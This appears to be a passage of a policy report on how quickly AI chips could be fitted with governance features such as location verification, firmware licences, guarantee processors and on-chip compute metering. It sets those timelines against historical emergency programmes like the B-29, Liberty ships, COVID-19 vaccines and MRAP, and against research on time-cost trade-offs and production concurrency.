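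A government could reduce that fear by promising to buy the output, but new factories would still take years to build. Reallocating existing capacity is much faster. In March 2026, when uncertainty over export rules stalled Nvidia's sales of its H200 chip to China, the company shifted manufacturing capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin. The shift could only have applied to wafers not yet in production, and Nvidia already had the new design ready. A governed accelerator could displace other chips in the same way, but only once its design was finished.

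### The shortage of 2020 to 2022

Car makers lost their place in the queue for chips when they cancelled orders early in the COVID-19 pandemic, expecting sales to fall. By the time demand recovered, chip manufacturers had given the capacity to other customers. Cars sat unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each, and CNAS puts the car industry's losses at $210 billion in 2021.

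In January 2021 Germany's economy minister asked Taiwan's government to help car makers get back into the queue for chips, and American and Japanese officials made similar appeals. TSMC gave priority to car chips and raised its output of microcontrollers, the small chips that run many parts of a car, by about 60 per cent that year. It is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to government pressure, since car makers were pleading for the same chips and TSMC had good commercial reasons to help them. The shortage still lasted into 2022.

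In September 2021 the US Commerce Department asked chip companies and their customers for data on inventories, orders and delivery times to get a clearer picture of supply and demand. Worried customers had been booking the same chips twice, which made demand look larger than it was. The double-booking continued to mislead manufacturers after the request, and they expanded too much and ended up with idle capacity and heavy losses. Those losses are one reason they were slow to build capacity for AI.

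Congress did not pass the CHIPS Act, which provided $39 billion in subsidies for semiconductor manufacturing, until late July 2022, when demand for many kinds of chip was already falling. TSMC had announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, when American officials were urging it to build in the United States. It began volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later, even though the factory uses a 4-nanometre process that TSMC already ran in Taiwan. Because the factory is in the United States, a US priority rating could apply to it directly.

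## Governance features for AI chips and the time each would take

A company can add some governance features without making a new chip, by changing the software on accelerators that are already running or fitting extra equipment around them. Only new circuits require tape-out and months of wafer processing. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical volume of a study for the British research agency ARIA, compares the speed and security of these three approaches. Software changes are the quickest to deploy but depend on the chip's existing, limited security. Circuits inside the chip give the best protection but take years to arrive. Added equipment falls between the two.

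### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Location verification is the software feature closest to wide use. It gives officials evidence that an exported chip is still in a permitted country. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were still getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

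The check works by timing a reply. Each chip holds a secret key. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new each time, the chip cannot have prepared the answer in advance. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

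*greatest possible distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2*

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. If a chip's reply arrives four milliseconds after a request is sent, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, or 400 if the signal travelled by fibre. An inspector who does not know the chip's processing time can count the whole delay as travel time, which gives a looser but still valid limit.

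Network congestion can make a chip look farther from a landmark than it is, but nothing can make it look nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close to the landmark, while a slow one proves very little, so landmarks need to be fairly near where the chips are supposed to be. Replies to several landmarks narrow down the chip's location further.

The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, that distance adds about a third of a millisecond to the round trip. That accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres from each other. The method also does not show what the chip is computing, so location checks alone could not enforce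 a limit on AI training.

Nvidia already has a tool that can do some of this, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said that neoclouds outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI computing, would have to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a small number compared with the three million accelerators that analysts expect Google alone to produce in 2026.

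Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips: "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which Nvidia has not confirmed. The chip industry had spent much of the year arguing that tracking might not work, and in March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

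Foster's account is plausible. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Google's parent, Alphabet, reportedly uses something similar to track its own accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory tracking, cites working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips.

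Trade associations want location tracking validated at global scale before Congress requires it. That would require deploying it widely first, so the demand would delay tracking indefinitely. Their worry about scale is reasonable, since a tool that works on 100,000 chips might raise too many false alarms on several million. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also warns that a mandatory location feature could introduce new security weaknesses, which is a good reason to test the feature carefully but not to abandon it.

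### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to use a mechanism that lets officials verify whether an advanced AI chip has been illegally diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Legis1.

On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to agree, approved adding the Act to the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that House leaders released the bill's text on 8 December, with new requirements for companies to track their chips. The next day The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) described Congress as on track to pass the bill within days. Congress has passed a defence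 bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the bill's House sponsor offered in June, contains the most detailed deadlines. Negotiators may have changed them since.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date if enacted in late December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days after enactment | July 2027 |
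| Proposed rules | 270 days after enactment | September 2027 |
| Final rules, requiring a mechanism for exported chips | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms required, if officials choose | Two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The original Chip Security Act set shorter deadlines than the version the committee passed in March (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The first requirement was due within 180 days instead of a year, and the assessment of stronger mechanisms within one year instead of two. The original also obliged officials to impose any stronger mechanisms they found appropriate, whereas the later version only allows them to. Rehman suspects that industry pressure caused the change. The dates are upper limits, so the Commerce Department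 could act sooner.

The deadline for requiring a mechanism would come 31 months after lawmakers introduced the bill. Deciding whether to require tracking will have taken 19 of those months, almost as long as the Marine Corps took to order mine-resistant vehicles. Nvidia announced its tool in the meantime, so engineering was not the main cause of the delay.

The Chip Security Act would do little to create AI chips with built-in governance features. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department could accept periodic inspections, or written assurances from a reliable company, instead of a feature in the chip. The text does not direct officials to require kill switches or physical hardware changes for location checks, and it exempts chips inside the United States. The Congressional Budget Office expected the work to need about ten extra staff and $12 million between 2026 and 2031 (*H.R. 3447,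 Chip Security Act*, 2026), which is enough to write export rules but not to run a crash programme.

### Operating licences in firmware

Firmware, the code that controls a device's basic functions, could enforce a rule as well as report on it. Many devices run only firmware digitally signed by the manufacturer, which makes it harder to replace than ordinary software. Petrie and Aarne suggest that modified firmware might make existing accelerators stop unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their permission to run. Renewal could depend on auditors receiving evidence of compliance with the rules.

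Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Firmware licences would use parts that already exist, but Petrie and Aarne say only that they *may* be possible on current chips, and rank them as fast without giving a number of months. Chip owners would also have to install the update, and they gain nothing from restricting their own chips. The hardware was not designed to resist tampering by a government, so firmware licences would suit a country regulating its own data centres better than a treaty between rivals.

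### A guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure

Petrie and Aarne's own proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), has two parts. The first is a guarantee processor, a small, separate computer that monitors how the accelerator is used and checks that use against agreed rules. The second is a secure enclosure that surrounds the hardware and reveals any attempt to tamper with it.

The system is flexible because its owners can update the rules, but only with the approval of parties named in advance. For example, two rival governments could each hold a signing key so that neither could change a limit alone. The guarantee processor would report whether the accelerator had followed the rules, but would not reveal how the developer's model worked. This matters because companies and governments would be reluctant to show their most valuable models to foreign inspectors.

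Engineers could add the guarantee processor to an existing machine in several ways. The simplest is to measure the accelerator from outside, as one prototype does by monitoring power use. Another is to plug the processor into a spare slot in the server. The most thorough is to replace the network card with one that contains the processor, so that data entering or leaving the accelerator has to pass through it. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so the network connection is a good place to check what they are doing.

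Petrie and Aarne think an outside company might be able to build the network version without the chip maker's help. That would remove the wait for Nvidia or Google to redesign a chip. The retrofit would resemble the work of American modification centres in the Second World War, where mechanics altered aircraft that had already left the factory.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to verify past use, tampering only has to leave evidence, because a government that wants to appear compliant will fear being caught. If the purpose is to guarantee future use, the owner might break the agreement openly and ignore the evidence, so the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone could get past the checks. It must not do this by accident, and it must let heat out of a chip that may draw 700 watts or more.

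Extra hardware also costs money and may slow the network. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 or 2 per cent normally, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and perhaps 20 per cent with support from senior leaders. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance a processor would lose by checking all data going in and out.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, about two and a half years after they wrote. They based the date on companies' plans to build many large data centres between 2025 and 2030, not on an engineering schedule. They still listed the enclosure and a trustworthy guarantee processor as future research. Large-scale use by the end of 2027 now looks very unlikely.

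### Metering computation on the chip

On-chip metering means counting the arithmetic operations that an accelerator performs, so that a regulator can check or limit the size of a training run. The European Union's AI Act already imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it relies on figures that companies report themselves. The amount of computation is:

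*total operations = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds*

A developer using 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice would reach the European threshold in about 29 days. Each chip would have performed only 10^21 operations, a ten-thousandth of the total, so a meter on one chip cannot detect a large training run. Either the chips have to combine their counts securely, or each chip needs a licence that covers a limited number of operations and must then be renewed.

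One of the three designs Ansari compares would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which can stop the chip when its licence runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The large number of blocks gives redundancy, but no single barrier protects them all.

A flexHEG guarantee processor could do the counting instead. Engineers can protect one enclosed processor more easily than thousands of blocks, though the whole count then depends on it. The cheapest design would adapt the counters Nvidia already builds into the H100, which record operations, memory use and network traffic. Nvidia meant them for finding software faults, and Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile owner. Ansari would start with the adapted counters, for domestic rules where cloud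 companies cooperate, and use enclosed processors where governments need stronger assurance.

### Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms

Metering is one of 20 mechanisms that Ansari rated in April 2026 on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. The ratings of the five monitoring mechanisms vary widely.

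| Mechanism | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | Each company sees only its own customers |
| Software that recognises AI training | Currently deployable with cooperative users, otherwise near-term | Not tested against deliberate evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Companies would have to coordinate |
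| Monitoring electricity use | Currently deployable for rough detection, otherwise near-term | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

The training detector, for example, has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but the users whose workloads it classified were not trying to hide anything. Ansari finds throughout the review that the mechanisms a treaty between rivals would need most, such as metering and enforcement inside the chip, are also the least mature.

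Ansari based these ratings on published research, not laboratory tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. A company could have an unpublished prototype. The pattern is still convincing because monitoring methods that work for a cloud company's own purposes have paying users, while nobody yet buys a chip for its ability to satisfy a foreign inspector.

### Where the estimate of up to eight years comes from

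Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely. The estimate comes from a report that Onni Aarne and colleagues wrote for CNAS. It applies to full implementation by leading chip companies, so it assumes that those companies are willing to do the work or that a government makes them.

The flexHEG study contains a similar estimate and explains more of the reasoning behind it. Aarne also co-wrote that study, so the two estimates should not count as independent evidence.

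| Estimate | Development | Replacing older chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and colleagues, for CNAS | 1.5 to 4 years | 4 years | 5.5 to 8 years |
| Petrie and Aarne, for circuits built into the accelerator | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

Petrie and Aarne call their development figure rough, noting that Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules and that some sources give three years for a major change of architecture. The range seems to describe ordinary commercial practice, without emergency powers or unlimited money. They also count from when the manufacturer begins active work, so the range excludes any time spent negotiating a treaty or passing a law.

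The one-year minimum looks too short for a feature that needs new silicon. OpenAI's unusually fast Jalapeño chip took about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, with deployment planned more than a year later. A company might finish within a year if it added a small, finished security block to a chip it was about to tape out, but not if it started from an idea.

The replacement figure is better supported. The research group Epoch AI studied how quickly each generation of Nvidia accelerators comes to make up most of the installed computing power. From this, Petrie and Aarne conclude that an old generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one is launched. Even if the old chips keep running, they become a small share of total computing power because so many faster chips are added.

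A simple model shows how much this depends on growth. If total computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year and every new chip is governed, then after *t* years:

*share of computing power that is ungoverned = 1 ÷ g^t*

If computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, the ungoverned share falls to 5 per cent in about 3.3 years, which is within Petrie and Aarne's range. It takes 4.3 years if computing power doubles each year, and 7.4 years if it grows by 50 per cent a year. A treaty that slowed the production of AI chips would therefore also delay the shift to governed chips.

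In the model, the ungoverned chips become a smaller share of the total, but their number stays the same, and together they can still train the same AI models as before. This would be tolerable if governments cared only about whoever had the most computing power. But if they wanted to prevent any training run above a fixed size, four years could be too optimistic unless they also registered or removed the older accelerators. Better algorithms make such a limit harder to enforce because they let developers do more with the same chips.

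More optimistic forecasts mostly concern simpler features. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that adding location checks to the data chips already transmit requires minimal technical change, and the Chip Security Act's one-year deadline reflects a similar view. Both are compatible with Aarne's estimate of several years for secure metering. The remaining disagreement is over whether added equipment could provide most of the security of new circuits without the wait. Petrie and Aarne think it might, but there is little evidence either way until someone builds and attacks a complete system.

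Hardware governance is practical partly because very few companies can make advanced chips. Ansari expects that to change in roughly the time the features would take to develop and spread, so governments that began late might need the cooperation of many more manufacturers.

### Testing against an adversary

Engineers can speed up ordinary reliability tests by running more units at once. Suppose a tamper sensor gives one false alarm per chip every ten years. A fleet of 100,000 chips would then have about 27 false alarms a day. To find out whether the rate is that high, engineers could run 1,000 chips for 11 days, or about 30 chip-years. If they saw no false alarms, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one per chip every ten years.

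Testing a sample of chips works for failures that occur at random. But if 1,000 chips all pass, that shows very little about whether a skilled attacker with time and a laboratory could defeat the design. The attacker looks for one weakness that the designers missed, and a weakness that would almost never cause trouble by chance matters a great deal if someone can trigger it at will. A vaccine trial is easier in this respect because a virus does not deliberately search for ways around the vaccine.

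Hiring more specialists to attack the chip would help, because they can look for different weaknesses at the same time. But they cannot test a corrected chip before the factory has made it. Suppose each round of attacks takes three months, and a fault in the circuits takes seven months to correct and manufacture. With *n* faults found in successive rounds, the time needed is:

*months of security testing = 3 + 10n*

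One serious fault would bring the total to 13 months and two would bring it to 23. If engineers could correct each fault in software within a month, two faults would take only 11 months. This favours designs that keep as much as possible in updatable code, with only a small, simple part fixed in silicon. The enclosure and the secret keys would still have to be right from the start.

How secure a feature must be also depends on the adversary. Ansari distinguishes companies, well-funded groups and states, and a feature that would stop a company from misreporting its training might not stop a state. Resistance to attack has no simple pass mark like the one regulators could set for COVID-19 vaccines before the trials, which was more than 50 per cent effectiveness. Officials in a hurry could therefore easily persuade themselves that a chip was secure enough.

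Tamper evidence makes the standard easier to meet, because inspectors need to catch only widespread cheating. If a government has tampered with a share *f* of its chips and inspectors examine *n* at random, then:

*chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n*

If 1 per cent of the chips have been altered, examining 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This assumes that inspectors can choose the chips freely and recognise tampering. Rehman makes a related criticism of the Chip Security Act, which provides for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice, as some nuclear inspections are.

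Finally, rival states have to trust the result. China would have reason to suspect that an American guarantee processor hid a means of spying on its data centres or shutting them down, and the United States would be equally wary of a Chinese one. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the design to be open source, so anyone can examine it. Each government would still want its own specialists to attack the chip, and might keep quiet about any weakness they found in case it was useful later.

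Even with a published design, each side must confirm for itself that the factory followed it. A foreign government could do this more easily for a separate guarantee processor than for circuits spread through a chip whose design Nvidia keeps secret, though circuits spread through the chip are the hardest to tamper with.

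## What the emergency programmes have in common and where they differ

Nobody has yet built a governed accelerator in a hurry, so evidence on what urgency can achieve must come from other equipment. The table compares six programmes. The B-29 represents American combat aircraft, and the dates for shells refer to the plan to make 100,000 rounds a month.

| | B-29 bomber | Liberty ship | COVID-19 vaccines (US) | Ventilators (Britain) | MRAP | 155 mm shells (US) |
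|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need date | August 1938 | September 1940 | January 2020 | 12 March 2020 | February 2005 | February 2022 |
| Go-ahead | September 1940 | December 1940 | April 2020 | 26 March 2020 | November 2006 | November 2022 |
| First unit | Spring 1944 | December 1941 | December 2020 | 13 April 2020 | April 2007 | Already in production |
| Useful quantity | December 1944 | September 1942 | May 2021 | 3 August 2020 | October 2007 | December 2028 at the earliest |
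| What existed beforehand | Experience with smaller bombers, but no design | Proven hull and engine, but too few yards | Most of the research | Penlon's anaesthesia machine | Working vehicles and a truck industry | Finished design and working plants |
| Stages shortened | Ramp, begun before the first flight | Design and ramp | Gaps between trials; ramp begun before approval | Design and qualification | Design; testing overlapped with production | Only the start of the ramp |
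| What was traded away | Reliability, and material for other aircraft | Speed, comfort and hull strength | Longer safety follow-up; many wasted doses | Full certification; money for unused designs | Mobility and common spare parts | Proof that the Texas plant's process worked |
| What needed repair later | Engines and many design details | Hatch corners and cracked hulls | Follow-up, completed during use | Little, as most went into storage | Maintenance; an all-terrain version | Machinery at the Texas plant |

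The five programmes that have reached a useful quantity all did so four to nine months after their first unit. The time from go-ahead to first unit varied far more, from 18 days for the ventilator to about three and a half years for the B-29. The wait for the go-ahead also varied, from two weeks to 25 months. Most of the difference in their timelines therefore arose before anyone had a usable product.

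The ramps are similar partly because of concurrency. Managers of the larger programmes built factories and began production while they waited for the first usable unit, so much of the ramp had already happened when that unit arrived. The date when a programme reached a useful quantity is also a matter of judgement.

### Four explanations of speed

Four advantages could explain why some programmes were fast: mature technology, spare capacity or factories that could switch products, tolerance of defects, and a clear and stable requirement. If one of these explanations is right, the programmes that had that advantage should be near the top of this table.

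| Programme | Months from go-ahead to useful quantity | Mature technology | Spare or convertible capacity | Tolerance of defects | Clear, stable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilators | 4 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| MRAP | 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccines | 13 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Liberty ship | 21 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| B-29 | 51 | No | No | Yes | Partly |
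| Shells | At least 73 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Shells are the weakest example of mature technology speeding up an emergency programme. The Army's factories had been making them for years, but the Army still doesn't have the quantity it planned. A mature product shortens design and qualification, but it doesn't guarantee that a new factory will work.

The vaccine programme tolerated defects least. Officials insisted on large trials, yet it produced a useful quantity sooner than the Liberty ship or B-29 programmes, whose buyers accepted serious faults.

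Of the emergency programmes, the British ventilator effort had the least stable requirement. Officials kept revising the specification, but Penlon still dispatched its first machine three days after the last revision. Such changes probably harm a new design more than one adapted from an existing product.

Spare or convertible capacity explains the order best. The Liberty ship fits this explanation least well, because contractors had to build most of the yards from scratch. But the shipbuilding industry had already begun to recover. *Acquisition in World War II*, by Bokel and Clark, reports that a federal programme of standard merchant ships had raised output in 1939 to more than twenty times the 1933 level. The Liberty programme therefore started with more capacity than the number of new yards suggests.

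The apparent success of the capacity explanation should be treated with some caution. Its two yeses, one partly and three noes would match the order of the programmes by chance one time in 60. However, anyone scoring these programmes already knows how they turned out, and testing four explanations makes it more likely that one will fit by luck. The match is also no longer perfect if time is counted from the need date, because the MRAP drops from second place to fourth, behind the vaccines and the Liberty ship.

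None of the four advantages explains the wait for a decision, since the MRAP had all of them and still waited 21 months. Complexity alone does not explain which programmes were slow. The shell programme was the slowest, although a shell is simpler than a ventilator and much simpler than a bomber.

### Why each further month costs more

Economists measure the trade-off between time and cost with an elasticity:

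*elasticity = percentage increase in cost ÷ percentage reduction in time*

An elasticity of 2 means that finishing 10 per cent sooner costs about 20 per cent more. It usually rises as the schedule gets shorter, because managers can make the cheapest time savings first.

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, shows how uncertainty alone can produce this pattern. Suppose engineers have *N* possible solutions to a problem. Each costs *M* to try, takes one period and fails with probability *q*. If they spread the attempts evenly over *T* periods and stop after the first success, then:

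*expected cost = M × (N/T) × (1 + q^(N/T) + q^(2N/T) + …), with T terms in the brackets*

Each term in the brackets is the chance that the engineers will need another batch, because every earlier attempt has failed. Scherer gives the example of ten attempts that each have a one in five chance of success, so that the chance of at least one success is 89 per cent. If each attempt takes a month and costs $1 million, the formula gives these results:

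| Attempts at a time | Average months | Average cost | Cost per month saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | $4.5 million | |
| 2 | 2.5 | $5.0 million | $0.25 million |
| 5 | 1.3 | $6.6 million | $1.5 million |
| 10 | 1.0 | $10.0 million | $10.3 million |

The last step is expensive because two times in three, at least one of the first five attempts succeeds and the other five are wasted. The step also saves only a third of a month on average. Across the table, the elasticity rises from about 0.25 to 2.

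Buyers who want near-certainty pay the most for speed. In Scherer's calculations, a buyer who wanted a 50 per cent chance of success paid about 1.4 times as much to run every attempt at once as to spread them over 25 periods. For a 99 per cent chance, the buyer paid 4.3 times as much. Scherer concluded that buyers should run more attempts in parallel when the benefits of success are larger. By that rule, backing six COVID-19 vaccines at once made sense, because every month of delay did great harm.

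The model leaves out what engineers can learn from each failure when they try solutions one at a time. This learning makes the slower plan even cheaper. The model also leaves out two benefits of running attempts in parallel, which are that rival teams may work harder and that the buyer can choose the best of several successes. Scherer thought these benefits were unlikely to reverse the general pattern.

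Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) presented data on the trade-off for 29 commercial product innovations and studied what determines its elasticity. They treated the elasticity as varying between projects, so an average from commercial products would be a poor guide to an emergency programme.

Slow programmes can also be expensive. Voltz (1992), in *Cost, Schedule, and Performance Tradeoffs in the Acquisition of Major Weapon Systems*, explains that a longer schedule adds overheads, while a compressed one squeezes more work into less time. The cheapest schedule lies somewhere in between, and a programme running more slowly than that can save both time and money by speeding up. Cutting the time spent waiting for decisions is probably the cheapest way to do so, because it requires no extra engineers or factories.

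In 1962 the economists Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer found that weapons programmes with longer delays tended to have larger cost overruns. The correlation was 0.57, according to Williamson (2014), in *A Systems Estimation Approach to Cost, Schedule, and Quantity Outcomes*. This need not contradict the trade-off between speed and cost, because Peck and Scherer measured departures from the plan, and a technical problem can make a programme both later and more expensive than planned. Their result therefore does not show how much it would cost to plan a shorter schedule.

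Later studies disagreed about even this relationship. *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules* (Drezner and Smith, 1990) found no link between cost growth and delay. A 1989 study that Williamson cites found that doubling the length of production, for the same number of weapons, added 7 to 10 percentage points to cost growth. The data are also poor. Williamson's data set lacked schedule-change figures for 56 per cent of programmes. Of the rest, 8 per cent finished early and 60 per cent finished late.

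### Adding people

Managers with money to spend on speed often hire more staff. The best-known warning against this is Brooks's law, which states that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". It comes from *The Mythical Man-Month*, which Brooks based on his experience managing IBM's OS/360 operating system. That project was late and cost several times the estimate. Brooks himself called the law an "outrageous oversimplification", according to History of Information's *Frederick Brooks Writes "The Mythical Man-Month" Enunciating "Brooks's Law" of Software Development*.

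The reason for the law is that newcomers need training from the people who are already doing the work. Suppose ten engineers have *L* months of work left and the manager hires ten more. For two months the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the original team's time. After that, all 20 work at full speed. The time to finish is:

*months to finish with the new staff = 1.5 + L/2*

In this example, hiring speeds up the project only if more than three months of work remain. With 12 months left, the new staff cut the remaining time to seven and a half months, but with two months left, they delay the finish by half a month.

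Larger teams also spend more time communicating. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 30 has 435. *The Mythical Man-Month* therefore treats people and months as interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without communicating.

Factory work comes much closer to this condition than design does. A note in *The Mythical Man-Month* cites an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can absorb about 30 per cent more staff a year. The leading American aircraft makers were able to nearly double their workforces every year between 1938 and 1943 because line production divided the work into small jobs that new workers could learn quickly.

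Meyer (2019), in *A theorem of software engineering*, argues that Brooks's law mainly describes bad management. Meyer prefers a result from research by Barry Boehm and Steve McConnell that extra staff can shorten a well-estimated software project, but never by more than about 25 per cent. The studies behind this limit give different figures for the cost of the time saved.

The 25 per cent limit applies to software and may not hold for other kinds of engineering. It also limits only what managers can gain from extra staff, and emergency programmes had other ways to save time, such as shortening the gaps between vaccine trials. Brooks's evidence was also limited, and in 1995 he remarked that other researchers had proved or disproved few of the book's propositions.

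### Producing before testing is finished

GAO has warned against concurrency in weapons programmes for decades. Its *Weapon Systems* (1990) described advanced weapons that did not work as intended because the Pentagon had started producing them before critical tests had succeeded. It argued that the United States could wait for better information because the security situation had changed, which implies that how much testing and production should overlap depends on how urgent the need is.

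The F-35 fighter is a recent example of concurrency, in which production starts before development is finished. In 2022 GAO noted that the Pentagon was buying up to 152 a year while development was still years behind schedule. Defense One (2022) reported that building more aircraft before operational testing ended increased the risk of expensive modifications. According to Inside Defense, the Pentagon put the cost of modifying early F-35s at $1.76 billion. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) says the programme exceeded its original cost by $250 billion, so these modifications amount to less than 1 per cent of the overrun. Concurrency was probably a fairly small part of the overrun, although the Pentagon's estimate covers only the early production lots.

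Starting production before the design is finished can be more damaging. The US Navy ordered six Constellation-class frigates for more than $3.4 billion before completing their basic design, and in November 2025 it stopped work on four of them. The Army produced nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that did not meet soldiers' needs. GAO reports that the Army will put them in storage and may use some for testing.

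Statistical studies have found a much weaker relationship than these examples suggest. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a Congressional Budget Office study, examined 14 weapons developed in the 1970s. It measured concurrency as the share of initial operational testing that the Pentagon planned to complete after authorising production.

| Level of concurrency | Programmes | Average share of testing after production approval | Average unit cost as a share of the plan | Average delay as a share of programme length |
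|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 79% | 288% | 49% |
| Medium | 5 | 45% | 233% | 71% |
| Low | 5 | 15% | 193% | 59% |

Concurrency explained about 14 per cent of the variation in cost growth and almost none of the variation in delay. The cost difference between the high- and low-concurrency groups depends heavily on one weapon, the Copperhead artillery shell, which cost more than five times as much as planned. Without it, the high-concurrency average falls to 208 per cent, close to the low-concurrency average. The cost figures include inflation.

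*Design Build Concurrency* (Birchler, Groo and Christle, 2009) measured overlap differently, as the share of development money authorised in the same years as production money. It found no consistent relationship between overlap and cost growth. In one comparison, programmes that planned little overlap did worse than those that planned a lot.

These results do not show that concurrency is harmless. Managers may choose more overlap when they are confident in a design, which would make overlap look safer than it is. They may also choose it when they are in a hurry, which would make it look riskier than it is if urgency raises costs in other ways. *Surveying Cost Growth*, a review of earlier research, lists urgency, technical difficulty and the amount of testing among the influences on cost growth.

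Both studies are also of limited use for judging speed, because Glass compared delivery dates with planned dates, and Birchler and colleagues studied only costs. Suppose an overlapped programme is planned to take 40 months and slips by half, so it finishes in 60. A sequential programme that finishes on time after 70 months has a better record against its plan, but its users wait ten months longer.

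### Failures and missing comparisons

American mobilisation for the First World War was a crash programme that largely failed. The War Industries Board, created in 1917, could set production priorities and bypass normal contracting procedures, and the government allowed some companies to start production without a contract. But few American weapons or tanks reached the battlefield in time, according to Bokel and Clark. The government had many of the powers it would use again in the 1940s, but the war ended 19 months after the United States entered it. Even with a proven design, the later Liberty ship programme took longer than that, needing 21 months to get from go-ahead to useful quantity.

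The Army's Division Air Defense gun (DIVAD), a peacetime programme, failed outright. The Army wanted to replace an inadequate weapon quickly and began production well before testing was complete. Tests then raised doubts about the gun's effectiveness, especially at long range, and the government cancelled the programme in August 1985 after buying 146 guns. The Pershing I missile of the 1960s also went into production more than two years before field testing, yet it met its most important goals without significant delays or extra cost. Glass describes both programmes as highly concurrent, so starting production early cannot alone explain their different results.

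DIVAD is missing from Glass's statistics because the sample included only weapons that the military deployed. Historical accounts have a similar bias, since people are more likely to study a programme that produced something famous. Suppose 30 out of 100 crash programmes succeed, and historians write about 80 per cent of the successes but only 20 per cent of the failures. Readers will find accounts of 24 successes and 14 failures, and may put the success rate at 63 per cent instead of 30.

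The selection of the six programmes in this comparison is biased in the same way, although including the shell programme reduces the bias a little. Relaxed requirements and priority ratings would deserve much less credit for success if most failed programmes had them too, but nobody has a list of the failures to check.

People also choose the starting dates after they know the result. The B-29's need date could be set as early as 1933, when the Air Corps wanted such a bomber. Even when comparing every programme on the same four dates, someone has to decide which document or meeting counts as recognising the need.

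The hardest problem is the lack of a comparison group. Voltz points out that nobody can know for certain what a weapon would have cost, or when it would have arrived, if the buyer had chosen a different specification. The British ventilator programme is only a partial exception, because adapted and new designs competed within it. Glass suggested that, for some important concurrent programmes, the Pentagon could prepare a second plan with as little overlap as possible and update it as engineers learned more. Analysts could then estimate how much time the overlap had saved.

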